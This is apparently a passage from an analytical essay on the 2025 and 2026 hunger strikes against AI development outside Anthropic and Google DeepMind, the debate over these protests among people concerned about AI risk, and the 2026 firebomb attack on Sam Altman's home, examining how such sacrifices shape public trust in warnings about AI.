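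Alarm about AI is also less tied to one party so far. Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders both took Coxon's warning seriously, whereas party was the best predictor of every answer in Dablander's survey. Thürmer and colleagues expect activism to do scientists less harm where their subject is less polarising. And if Kotcher's team was right that people punish unpopular proposals more than advocacy itself, a researcher who calls for a pause in AI development should be fairly safe, since a pause had majority support in the Bryson Gillette survey. That applies to making the case in an article or an interview. None of these experiments tested an AI researcher who was arrested while making it.

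## The 2025 hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and stopped eating. Police had previously arrested him for chaining shut the doors of OpenAI's offices in the same city. Within about a week, two men had begun hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London, and a fourth person was fasting in India. These protests are the nearest thing to a test of whether fasting makes a warning about AI more convincing, but nobody designed them as a test or measured their effect.

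### The strikers

Reichstadter, a 45-year-old father of two, used to run a jewellery business in Florida. He told Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, that he had put a 20-year career on hold in 2022 and moved to San Francisco to warn people about advanced AI. He founded Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. He had protested for other causes before AI. The technology site Futurism reported that he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's 2022 decision overturning *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights. That year he also went on hunger strike in Miami over climate change, for 14 days according to The SF Standard and 15 according to Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025).

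That history is strong evidence that he means what he says. But he also resembles the extremist in Lohmann's model, who acts regardless of what information he has. An observer can't easily tell whether he fasted because he had studied the evidence on AI or because he is the kind of person who goes on hunger strikes.

Michaël Trazzi, 29, had better credentials for warning about AI. He studied computer science and AI in Paris and researched AI safety at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. He then moved into podcasts, short videos and a documentary about AI policy. He began his hunger strike outside DeepMind around 5 September, and Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him. Reichstadter told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that the three had not planned their strikes together, though Trazzi said he was there partly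 to support Reichstadter.

| Striker | Place | Length | Demand | When he said he would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco | 30 days | Stop developing advanced AI now, or explain face to face why not | When Dario Amodei agreed to meet him |
| Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London | About a week | Pledge publicly to halt if all the other major companies do | His opening statement gave no date |
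| Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London | 16 days | The same pledge | After one to three weeks, unless Google acted |

Trazzi fainted, and two doctors advised him to stop. He announced on 11 September that he had ended his strike, The SF Standard reported. By following their advice, he showed that he was at least open to evidence about his own body, which is more than people usually expect of a zealot. Sheremet finished within the period he had set himself. Reichstadter had promised to continue until Amodei met him, but he stopped after 30 days, apparently without a meeting. That should reassure anyone who feared he was set on dying, but it also gives the next company that receives such an ultimatum some reason to wait it out.

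### An ultimatum and a conditional pledge

Reichstadter left a letter for Amodei on the first day of his strike, or on 2 September according to Zhou. In it, he asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything in his power to stop the global race. If Amodei refused, Reichstadter wanted him to explain in person what gave him the right to endanger everyone else.

Amodei could not have granted the first request without abandoning the work for which investors had just given his company about $13 billion. Reichstadter made the second request, a meeting, his condition for eating again, and a reasonable opponent could have agreed to it because it would have taken an hour. But granting a hunger striker a meeting gives other people a reason to try the same thing, so Anthropic had a motive to stay silent even if Amodei sympathised.

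Trazzi's demand was more modest. In a statement reproduced in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), he asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models (the most capable ones) if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Hassabis could have said this without stopping anything. Trazzi hoped that if enough leaders made the same promise, a coordinated pause would follow.

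Trazzi worded his demand a little loosely. In his Business Insider essay, *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), he wanted Hassabis to promise not to release another frontier model, which would have left DeepMind free to train one and use it internally. That is a large gap, because the essay explains that his main fear is AI that automates its own research. Reporters blurred the demands further. The SF Standard wrote that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies paused too, but Reichstadter's statement contained no such condition.

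Neither company immediately answered Business Insider's request for comment, and Anthropic had made no public response when The SF Standard published its story in mid-September. Anthropic evidently let Reichstadter sit there. Like the police chief in Albany, Georgia, it did not inflict the one-sided harm that could have angered onlookers.

### Emergency, conscience and Sodom

All three men described the situation as an emergency. Reichstadter's opening statement, which *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* gives in full, ends: "Let us act as if this emergency is real." Sheremet asked how anyone could expect the public to respond properly if the people who saw the danger did not treat it as an emergency. Some climate scientists give the same reason for getting arrested. As the worked example suggested, the appeal works best on people who already believe there is an emergency.

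Reichstadter's best argument, which he made to The SF Standard, was that Anthropic was building technology "that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk". People can check that without trusting a hunger striker. Amodei signed the statement on extinction, and in a 2023 interview he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong, on the scale of human civilisation, at between 10 and 25 per cent. Someone who takes that estimate seriously may find Reichstadter's hunger strike easier to understand than Amodei's decision to keep building the technology.

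In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, an interview recorded halfway through, he also said he couldn't live with himself unless he did everything in his power to ensure that his children had a world to grow up in. Most parents would sympathise, and having children gives him the kind of personal stake that people expect campaigners to have. But he is also appealing to conscience, which does little to reassure anyone who suspects he is a zealot.

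Reichstadter's references to the Bible were riskier. On a video call with Sheremet, with a reporter listening, he retold the story of Sodom, in which Abraham persuades God to spare a wicked city if it contains ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. The story made some sense for his purpose, since he was trying to reach the consciences of the staff, but it also cast the company as a city so evil that it deserves destruction, with perhaps a few good people in it. A reader who knows only that a man has eaten nothing for nearly two weeks and is comparing an office to Sodom may think of Harold Camping before Geoffrey Hinton. Reichstadter cited Hinton in the same article, but he couldn't control whether readers would remember his sober reasons or his apocalyptic ones.

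Reichstadter also seemed less likely than Trazzi to give up his position. In the *Day 16 Hunger Strike* interview, he said that Stop AI thinks superintelligence is too dangerous ever to be built, whereas the rival group Pause AI thinks nobody should build it until they can do so safely. Pause AI has therefore named the evidence that would change its mind, which Stop AI has not, even if its reasons are excellent. But Reichstadter did not oppose all AI. He told Business Insider that limited systems without the same risks could do great things.

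He cited the civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, as a precedent, saying that the authorities arrested 5,000 schoolchildren there and the country changed its mind. But the country also saw the Birmingham police turn dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators, and nothing similar happened on Howard Street.

In the same interview, Reichstadter discussed why Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was not on hunger strike. "People can find many different reasons not to do things," he said. The remark was unwise because few people are more certain of the danger than Yudkowsky, so an observer could conclude that it takes more than believing the warning to make someone fast. Reichstadter would presumably say it takes courage, but a sceptic could explain the difference in other ways.

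Trazzi sounded more like an analyst. He conceded in his essay that current models can't directly cause a catastrophe. He was worried about future AI that could improve itself without human oversight and might, for instance, become far better than any person at engineering viruses. He thought this more likely than not before 2030. He said he was striking to align his actions with his beliefs.

Before he began his own strike, Trazzi had also explained why Anthropic was a sensible target for Reichstadter. Stop AI had already got into trouble at OpenAI, whose guards would probably remove a striker sooner. He thought a hunger strike would cause more argument inside Anthropic because more of its employees cared about safety. Amodei had spoken publicly about the risks and would look inconsistent if he acted against the strike. Amodei was also more likely than OpenAI's leaders to agree to a meeting,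 and other strikes might follow. Biggs notes that protesters tend to hide such calculations, but Trazzi published his. Although they don't amount to a detailed strategy, they show that he weighed one option against another.

### What the newspapers made of it

Zhou's article in The Epoch Times gave the fullest account of the argument. It sets out Reichstadter's view that safeguards will not stop determined people from getting a capable model to design biological weapons. It describes Anthropic's report, published days before the strike, that criminals had used its model Claude for hacking and extortion against 17 organisations. It also quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who thought a future AI might outwit people but present systems don't work well enough to do so. Readers could use this information to assess the warning without forming an opinion of Reichstadter.

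Business Insider's news report focused on who the men were and what they wanted. It quoted Amodei on job losses but never explained how AI might kill anyone. That explanation was in a separate essay by Trazzi, which Business Insider also published. The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development* gave many of the same biographical details, so the strikers' careers and arrests were reported at least as widely as their reasons.

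Other writers focused on Reichstadter's body. An SFGate report excerpted in Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* begins with how long he had gone without calories and describes him hunched in a rollator, a wheeled walking frame with a seat. RealClearBooks' *Inside the AI Resistance* (2026) describes him as "almost frail" but calm, alone in the shadow of a ten-storey building. Such details invite pity, but they are hard to avoid because the news is a hunger striker's condition rather than opinions he had already made public.

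A Telegraph headline, quoted in *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025), used the most damaging words, calling the strikers "Anti-AI Doom Prophets". A prophet is someone who claims to know the future without needing evidence. Many more people see a headline than read the article, which in this case was fairer. It reported that Hassabis himself had repeatedly warned of the risks, and that some people fear a runaway superintelligence could choose to eliminate humanity.

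Futurism's early report aired a different objection, that AI companies promote the idea of a race to AGI to keep investors interested, frighten regulators and win military contracts. Reichstadter had nothing to sell, so nobody could accuse him of promoting it for those reasons. But he relied on the companies' own statements about what they were building, and a reader who thinks those statements are hype could see him as sincere but misled.

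"Prophets" seems to be about as close as the coverage came to calling the strikers zealots. Mrinank Sharma got harsher coverage five months later for a resignation letter that included a poem. Reporters may find it awkward to mock a hungry person they have just met, or the three men's simple demand may have been easier to take at face value than Sharma's footnoted letter.

### The argument among people who feared AI

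The harshest criticism of the strikes came from people who shared much of the strikers' fear. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible and often work on AI safety. LessWrong, a site devoted to clear reasoning, has hosted debates about AI catastrophe for well over a decade.

A commenter on the EA Forum, responding to Reichstadter's strike, had no good rule for telling legitimate protest from "delusional self-harm", but thought the strike felt more like the latter. The commenter reasoned that a hunger strike can either coerce its target or win attention by demonstrating commitment through sacrifice. This one had no chance of coercing Anthropic. It was also unlikely to win attention, because AI safety was not about to become a major public issue and Anthropic wasn't the most famous offender. The strike would therefore mostly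 reach people who already agreed, and a cynic might say its hidden purpose was to prove loyalty to other radicals. With so little to gain, the commenter gave more weight to the harm Reichstadter was doing to himself and the danger that others would copy him for attention, and so voted the post down and reported it to the moderators.

The comment is a clear example of reading sacrifice as a failure of judgement. The commenter doubted Reichstadter's judgement because his tactic seemed futile, but did not dispute that AI is dangerous.

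Another member was undecided about hunger strikes but thought that effective altruists dismissed them far too quickly. After reviewing research on large non-violent protests, this member was about 90 per cent confident that such protests work, yet kept meeting people who insisted they were useless or harmful. Hunger strikes are different enough that the research might not apply to them, but the member argued that people's hunches about protest are unreliable in either case. Seven readers soon marked their agreement and none disagreed, which led the member to suspect that the typical reader was less pessimistic than the typical commenter.

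The reply makes a fair case against certainty, which is all its author claimed to do. But the original doubt remains. People who underrate marches may still be right about a lone hunger striker, because much of what a march conveys comes from how many people take part.

On LessWrong, the main critic was Mikhail Samin, who wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence everywhere. He expressed deep respect for the strikers' courage but wished they hadn't started. In his view, a hunger strike can be powerful if the public already thinks the demand is just, the target must either concede or look like a villain, and the striker has supporters and a sound strategy. He thought these strikes failed on most counts. He argued that they showed the public that somebody was terrified of AI, when the public needed to hear that scientists think it might kill everyone, and why. He expected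 the strikes to make the warning seem even more fringe. Samin had also talked to Reichstadter beforehand, and used the term "vibe-protesting" for what he saw as acting on a feeling about what the moment required, with no worked-out idea of how it would help.

Trazzi answered that most of this applied to Reichstadter, and Samin agreed. Trazzi said he had never painted Hassabis as a villain, had thought a good deal about his reasons and felt the opposite of powerless. He added that the demand fitted what Hassabis had already said about safety. Samin countered that a hunger strike always casts its target as a villain, and that a pledge to stop if everyone else stopped would change nothing, because everyone would stop only if governments made them. Samin thought it would be better to ask Hassabis to call on governments to do that. Others thought it helped that the pledge would change nothing,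 because DeepMind would lose nothing by agreeing and campaigners would gain a good deal of publicity. One person also liked the demand because it forces a company to say whether it objects to any pause or only to pausing alone.

Before Trazzi began his strike, a friend or acquaintance argued to him that DeepMind could safely ignore him if he was unwilling to die. If he was willing and did die, the person argued, the world would lose someone useful and DeepMind should still ignore him. According to this person, Trazzi's main answer was that others might join in. Sheremet did, but he had set a limit of one to three weeks, so the same person thought he was clearly not threatening to die. The time limit removed the suspicion that Sheremet wanted to die, but it also removed most of his leverage.

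Another commenter worried that people recruited to the cause might take greater risks than the person who inspired them. One participant feared that people who were already suicidal would use the cause as a justification instead of getting help. Imitation was a realistic concern. Trazzi and Sheremet followed Reichstadter within days, Reichstadter fasted again in 2026, and 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in late November 2026 (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*).

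A few people thought that critics should keep quiet out of solidarity, since the strikers and their friends would probably read the thread. Others replied that a community afraid to criticise a sacrifice would have no way of correcting its mistakes and would end up with more needless sacrifices. This exchange should reassure anyone who suspects the whole movement of zealotry, because zealots do not usually urge people to stop sacrificing themselves for the cause.

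The critics were an unusual audience, though. Samin wrote that he would give his own life for some small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, but he objected that people who think they face such a choice have usually miscalculated. Because he already had his own view of the danger, he could reject Reichstadter's tactics without changing that view. A passer-by who knows nothing about AI can't separate the tactics from the warning so easily, and may take a bad tactic as a sign that the warning is bad too. The debate also suggests that people who agree with a cause don't always approve of a sacrifice for it. In Biggs's account, sympathisers should respond with gratitude and a sense of obligation. Some sympathisers did, while others wanted the strikers to stop.

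### What the strikes achieved

The strikes won modest attention. *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), which announced a 22-minute documentary about the protest, listed coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News. Samin had said he would partly change his mind if the strikes went viral in the United States with a good message, and he and Trazzi had agreed to take stock later. Trazzi offered the film as his answer. There is little sign that the strikes did go viral there. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts reached a far larger audience a year later.

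Sympathy is harder to measure. A construction worker in Anthropic's building gave Reichstadter a bottle of water. Trazzi said that people of all kinds had encouraged him in the street, including employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony, and that the strike had support inside DeepMind. These reports come from Trazzi himself, and people tend to be kind when speaking to a hungry man. A sceptic on LessWrong pointed out that some DeepMind employees were already very pessimistic about AI, and doubted that meeting a striker would change what they did.

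Nobody appears to have polled the public about the strikers, so it is unknown whether people thought them sincere or sensible, or whether hearing about them made anyone think AI was more dangerous. Reichstadter said that many of the people he talked to in the street told him straight away that AI would end up killing everyone, but they presumably thought so before they met him.

The coverage does include one convert, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who sat with Reichstadter one Friday and said she might begin a hunger strike too. She told The SF Standard that she had become concerned about AI about three months earlier, after meeting him and other activists at a protest about immigration. He evidently helped persuade her, but he did so before his hunger strike began. She also worried about jobs, privacy and the environmental impact of data centres, so she had not simply adopted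 his case.

Neither company stopped developing AI, but Trazzi's demand has the better claim to some success. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other major AI company were willing to join. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him as replying, "I think so." Stop The AI Race (2026), a campaign Trazzi later helped organise, told its supporters that this had been the main request of the September protest.

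Hassabis's answer was close to what the striker had asked for, but the question was a hypothetical one about what he would advocate, and he made no commitment on DeepMind's behalf. He also said that he was already on record about what he would like to happen, and that scientific collaboration as AGI approached was a long-standing dream of his. No public evidence shows that the strike influenced the question or the answer. In July 2026 he went further and called for government oversight, with the possibility of a coordinated slowdown if testing uncovered major risks. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* linked this to a recent proposal by influential researchers, who are a more likely influence than the two men who had sat outside his office ten months earlier.

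Campaigners continued to call for the conditional pledge after the hunger strikes. On 21 March 2026, Stop The AI Race marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's xAI, asking each chief executive to promise to pause if every other major company did. The organisers' page lists 189 attendees, Futurism reported nearly 200, and Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens". Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. Reichstadter took part, along with former tech workers, researchers and members of other campaign groups.

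The hunger strike may have helped bring the marchers together, since it gave Trazzi a public profile and a ready-made demand. But six months had passed, and the organisers had newer grievances, including Anthropic's decision to drop a commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. Some of the marchers would no doubt have come without the strike.

The march gave Trazzi the numbers he had lacked outside DeepMind, but the demand was still hard to get across. Futurism reported that the protesters wanted "a complete stop to AI development", leaving out the condition that made the demand reasonable. Campbell kept the condition, quoted Trazzi on AI that can improve itself, and then discussed the White House's plans for AI legislation with a professor and a state senator. Campbell's report did not mention Trazzi's hunger strike.

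## The 2026 hunger strikes and the attack on Sam Altman

On 23 November 2026, almost fifteen months after Reichstadter set up his chair outside Anthropic, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike at the same company's headquarters. The two protests would have looked much alike to a passer-by, but public perception of the cause had changed between them. A man who had written about human extinction had allegedly tried to murder Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which gave people a reason to fear anyone devoted to the cause. The cause had also become more respectable because Anthropic's own chief executive had called for AI development to slow down.

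### Kirchner's disappearance

Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI with Reichstadter in 2024. Both men had previously taken part in Pause AI, whose American branch is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore. In Sharon Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Elmore says she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law as civil disobedience, which Pause AI rejects.

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner, then 27, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". Goldman also reports an alleged assault on Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during an internal dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. Kirchner then disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026.

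The lockdown and Kirchner's disappearance are facts. The reports of threats come from people who called the police, and the assault is an allegation. Because Kirchner is missing, the public has heard only other people's accounts of what he said and did.

In July 2026 the Israeli news site ynet published an article by Raphael Kahan under a Hebrew headline saying that a leader of the movement against AI (presumably Kirchner) had vanished and that activists were preparing for war. According to the article's summary, his disappearance had raised fears of a violent struggle against technology companies and their computing infrastructure. His disappearance is weak evidence of such a struggle, but he had helped to run a group whose members were willing to go to jail, and people could easily imagine him going further.

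### The attack on Altman's home

At about 3.37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. In an affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) identifies the thrower as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. She alleges that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and, according to the affidavit, found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document he had apparently written.

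One part of the document was about "our impending extinction". Another listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must lead by example and show that he was "fully sincere" in his message.

If the allegation is true, he saw murder as a costly signal that would prove he meant what he said. An attack would prove that, but readers of the document had no reason to doubt his sincerity. They already had good reason to doubt his judgement, and an attack could only add to that doubt.

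California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes incendiary devices in US law. He pleaded not guilty in the state case. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that his lawyer said in July he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

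Some of the official language was more careful than the coverage. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), US attorney Craig Missakian promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press quoted the promise without the condition. The official statement also said that defendants are presumed innocent until proven guilty.

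If the defence is right about the psychosis, the attack is weak evidence of what fear of AI leads most people to do. But observers may never hear about the diagnosis, or may draw a different lesson from it. Bodily sacrifice already makes people wonder whether a protester is ill, and a well-publicised case of an apparently ill man acting on a fear of extinction could make them quicker to wonder.

### What connected the suspect to the groups

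Reporters soon found that Moreno-Gama had used online forums run by both Pause AI and Stop AI. Pause AI said that he had joined its Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he posted that "we are close to midnight" and that it was time to act. Elmore told Goldman that the server was public and separate from the channels Pause AI US uses for organising, and that Moreno-Gama had never held an official role.

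Stop AI said that he introduced himself on its public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone gave him a firm yes, and he stopped posting several months before the attack.

Both groups condemned the violence and said he had never been a member. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but their accounts were specific enough for investigators to check against the message records. In June, police were still trying to find out whether anyone had helped him. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) described a search for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, and mentioned no link between her and any activist group. The public record shows contact with the groups' forums, but not that either group directed, encouraged or knew about an attack.

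The attack still hurt the groups. Elmore was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and she landed to questions about a man she had never heard of. She said she felt "really smeared". Stop AI said publicly that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. Valerie Sizemore, one of its five co-leaders, said some members had become anxious about being associated with the attack.

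### Why commitment can look like danger

The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that when people like Eliezer Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action. She accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom" and that young, anxious followers can be radicalised without anyone calling for violence.

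The belief that everyone will soon die, and that a few named executives are responsible, can seem to justify violence. Most people who hold this belief reject violence, because they think killing is wrong or that it would make matters worse. But those reasons are separate from the warning, so an outsider who hears only the warning may not know that the speaker holds them.

A hunger strike adds to this problem because the striker tells the world that ordinary limits no longer apply to what he will do to himself. Reichstadter said in 2025 that he had to do everything in his power, which most listeners would have taken as a parent's figure of speech. After the attack on Altman's home, the same listeners might wonder what "everything" includes. Seeing how much a striker is willing to give up doesn't tell them what he would refuse to do to other people.

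A fast is also evidence of restraint, because the person fasting believes there is an emergency but chooses to harm himself rather than others. Sizemore similarly argued that non-violent organising mattered all the more because it could "give people something other than violence to do". She may be right, although no evidence shows whether such protests reduce anger or increase it.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against equating people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He said the Luddites objected to how machines were disrupting their lives and turned to violence after nobody listened. He thought it was wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. His account and Weiss-Blatt's lead to opposite advice, since she wants the people giving the warning to answer for its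 effects and he wants society to engage with them. A single attack, by a man whose lawyer says he was psychotic, is not enough evidence to decide which of them is right.

Labels blur the distinction Lubrano wanted people to draw. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer" in its headline. Five months later, Taylor Lorenz accused Jacob Coxon of "doomer posting" for resigning from Anthropic and describing his colleagues' fears. Using "doomer" for both a man accused of attempted murder and a researcher who left his job can lead people to view the researcher with some of the suspicion they have of the accused man.

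Although he was the target of the attack, Altman did not dismiss the warning about AI along with the man who had allegedly acted on it. Hours after the attack, he published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would discourage the next attacker. He also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", while asking people to calm their rhetoric and tactics.

### The warning becomes mainstream

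Over the following months, the companies themselves made the warning much harder to dismiss. The main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a more capable successor, which then builds a better one. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) summarises a statement Anthropic published on the subject in June 2026. The company said its model Claude could already run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, though people were still better at deciding which experiments were worth running. It acknowledged that a model able to build its own successor could make it easier for humans to lose control.

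The AI company employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. In a 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause, so he asked for much less than any of the hunger strikers did.

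Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that AI could end humanity, according to TechSpot. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that the company said in its filing that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement. A sceptic could dismiss the first statement, because prospectuses list all sorts of unlikely risks, partly to protect companies from lawsuits. The second is harder to dismiss, because it concerns something the company says has already happened.

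Protesters had been waiting for this kind of support. In March, Trazzi told reporters at the march that "the lab CEOs themselves" said the risk was real, Futurism reported. By November, a protester could quote a company's filing to the financial regulator, which people could believe without trusting the protester.

More respectable AI risk warners faced a different suspicion, about their motives. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the conservative student paper The Stanford Review, alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, using a network of political committees, charities and research groups. Davis reported that prominent accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, had accused Anthropic of being disingenuous about safety. It is fairly hard to accuse a hunger striker of trying to sell shares,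 though he could still be accused of taking part in somebody else's campaign.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how the attack and the new respectability might combine. In that example, observers began with odds of 4:1 that a warner was a sober expert rather than a zealot. A fast cut the odds to 1:5, because they thought a zealot was 20 times as likely to fast. Suppose the attack has since doubled the proportion of warners whom observers take for zealots, and reduced the proportion they take for opportunists by the same amount. The same fast now leaves the odds at 1:10. But suppose also that observers think a sober expert is five times as likely to fast as they did before, because they have heard chief executives describe an emergency. The odds then rise to 1:2, which is better than in 2025 but still worse than if the warner had not fasted.

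These numbers are invented, and the second supposition could be wrong. In 2025 a hunger striker could say that nobody in power was listening. By late 2026 senators, chief executives and more than a thousand employees were discussing a slowdown. A level-headed person then had easier ways to be heard, so observers may find a fast harder to excuse. This applies most strongly to insiders like Coxon. An unknown 22-year-old could reasonably reply that he still had no access to senators.

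The general public may not have moved as far as the industry either. In April the Associated Press cited Stanford University's annual AI Index, which found that most people thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, although nervousness was growing. People who don't see AI as an emergency are still unlikely to think a sensible person would go on hunger strike over it.

### City Hall and the stock market debut

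Reichstadter fasted again in September 2026, this time at San Francisco City Hall. The choice of a government building fitted the statement he wrote when he ended his strike at Anthropic. In it, as quoted in UnHerd's *Inside the AI Resistance*, he condemned a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race" that flourished under the protection of "corrupt and inept governments".

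It was at least Reichstadter's third hunger strike, after one in Miami over climate change and 30 days outside Anthropic. Observers learn less from each new fast because they already know that he fasts. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the same month. His departure was news in a way that another fast by Reichstadter could not be, because he had been an insider until that week and nobody outside the industry knew his name.

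More than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026), an article for the local news site Mission Local. By half past two, police had handcuffed at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. The crowd had thinned by then, but those who remained chanted "Stop AI!" as officers dragged one protester away. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) described the demonstrators as AI researchers and community members.

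The timing helped the protesters more than the arrests themselves did. Pho noted that the flotation was creating new paper millionaires, and that Anthropic had invoked the end of the world in the run-up to it. People who suspect that warnings about AI are marketing could see that others were making money that day while the protesters were in handcuffs. The protesters were suffering for their warning, but that didn't show which side was right about the danger.

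Blocking a door is disruptive, so the experiments on extreme protest apply more directly to the arrests than to a fast. They suggest that the blockade probably lost the group some support. It was still far less extreme than the violence of April, and anyone who treats the two as the same is making the mistake that Lubrano warned about. Pho accurately identified Reichstadter as a co-founder of Stop AI, though the group says it removed him the year before. A casual reader could easily take him for its leader, and an organisation will struggle to distance itself from its founders while they keep getting arrested beside its members.

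### Callender's eight conditions

Callender began his fast four days later. Davis reported that Callender had already demonstrated against both Anthropic and OpenAI in the preceding months. His slogan was "stop doing RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. A photograph in Pho's report showed a sign on which the letters stood for "really stupid idea". A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving Day, several supporters sat with him around a table of empty plates.

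News reports disagreed about how long Callender had been fasting. On 27 November, TechSpot and *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) put him on his third day. Davis put him on his fifth, counting from his first daily update on 23 November. Callender called 26 November day four in his post that day, and a sign beside him on 30 November read day eight, so Davis was right and the other reports were about two days out of date. By the same count, he reached his tenth day on 2 December, when Pho reported that he was still fasting.

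He published eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them came about.

| Condition for ending the fast | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products | Anthropic |
| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty | Anthropic |
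| Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI research, development and training | Governments |
| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the country | State or federal government |
| Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Researchers |
| He decides that he could use his time better, for example on improving human cognition | Callender |
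| His health falls below limits he has set for himself | Callender |
| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | Nobody in particular |

Callender's list is the best evidence any of the hunger strikers has offered that his commitment depends on reasons. A zealot, in the sense used here, would carry on whatever the evidence. Callender named a scientific advance that would end his fast, presumably because people who understood how an AI agent makes decisions would have a better chance of controlling it. He also allowed that he might be wasting his time. Reichstadter's only published condition in 2025 was a meeting with Amodei, and he had to abandon it. Callender can go home without breaking his word whenever he thinks of something more useful to do.

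The health limits matter for the same reason. They show that he does not intend to die, which should reassure anyone who thought the fast was a disguised suicide. TechSpot said that stopping for his health, or for a collapse of infrastructure, sounded "pretty sensible".

The list may look less sober to a reader without any background. Planning for 72 hours of social collapse can sound prudent or paranoid, depending on how likely the reader thinks a collapse is. Callender also wrote about the "marginal use of my time", a normal phrase among effective altruists but an odd one for a starving man to use. A list of eight conditions is also hard to report. Journalists had trouble keeping track of the single condition in Trazzi's demand, and most people will probably remember only "AI might kill everyone".

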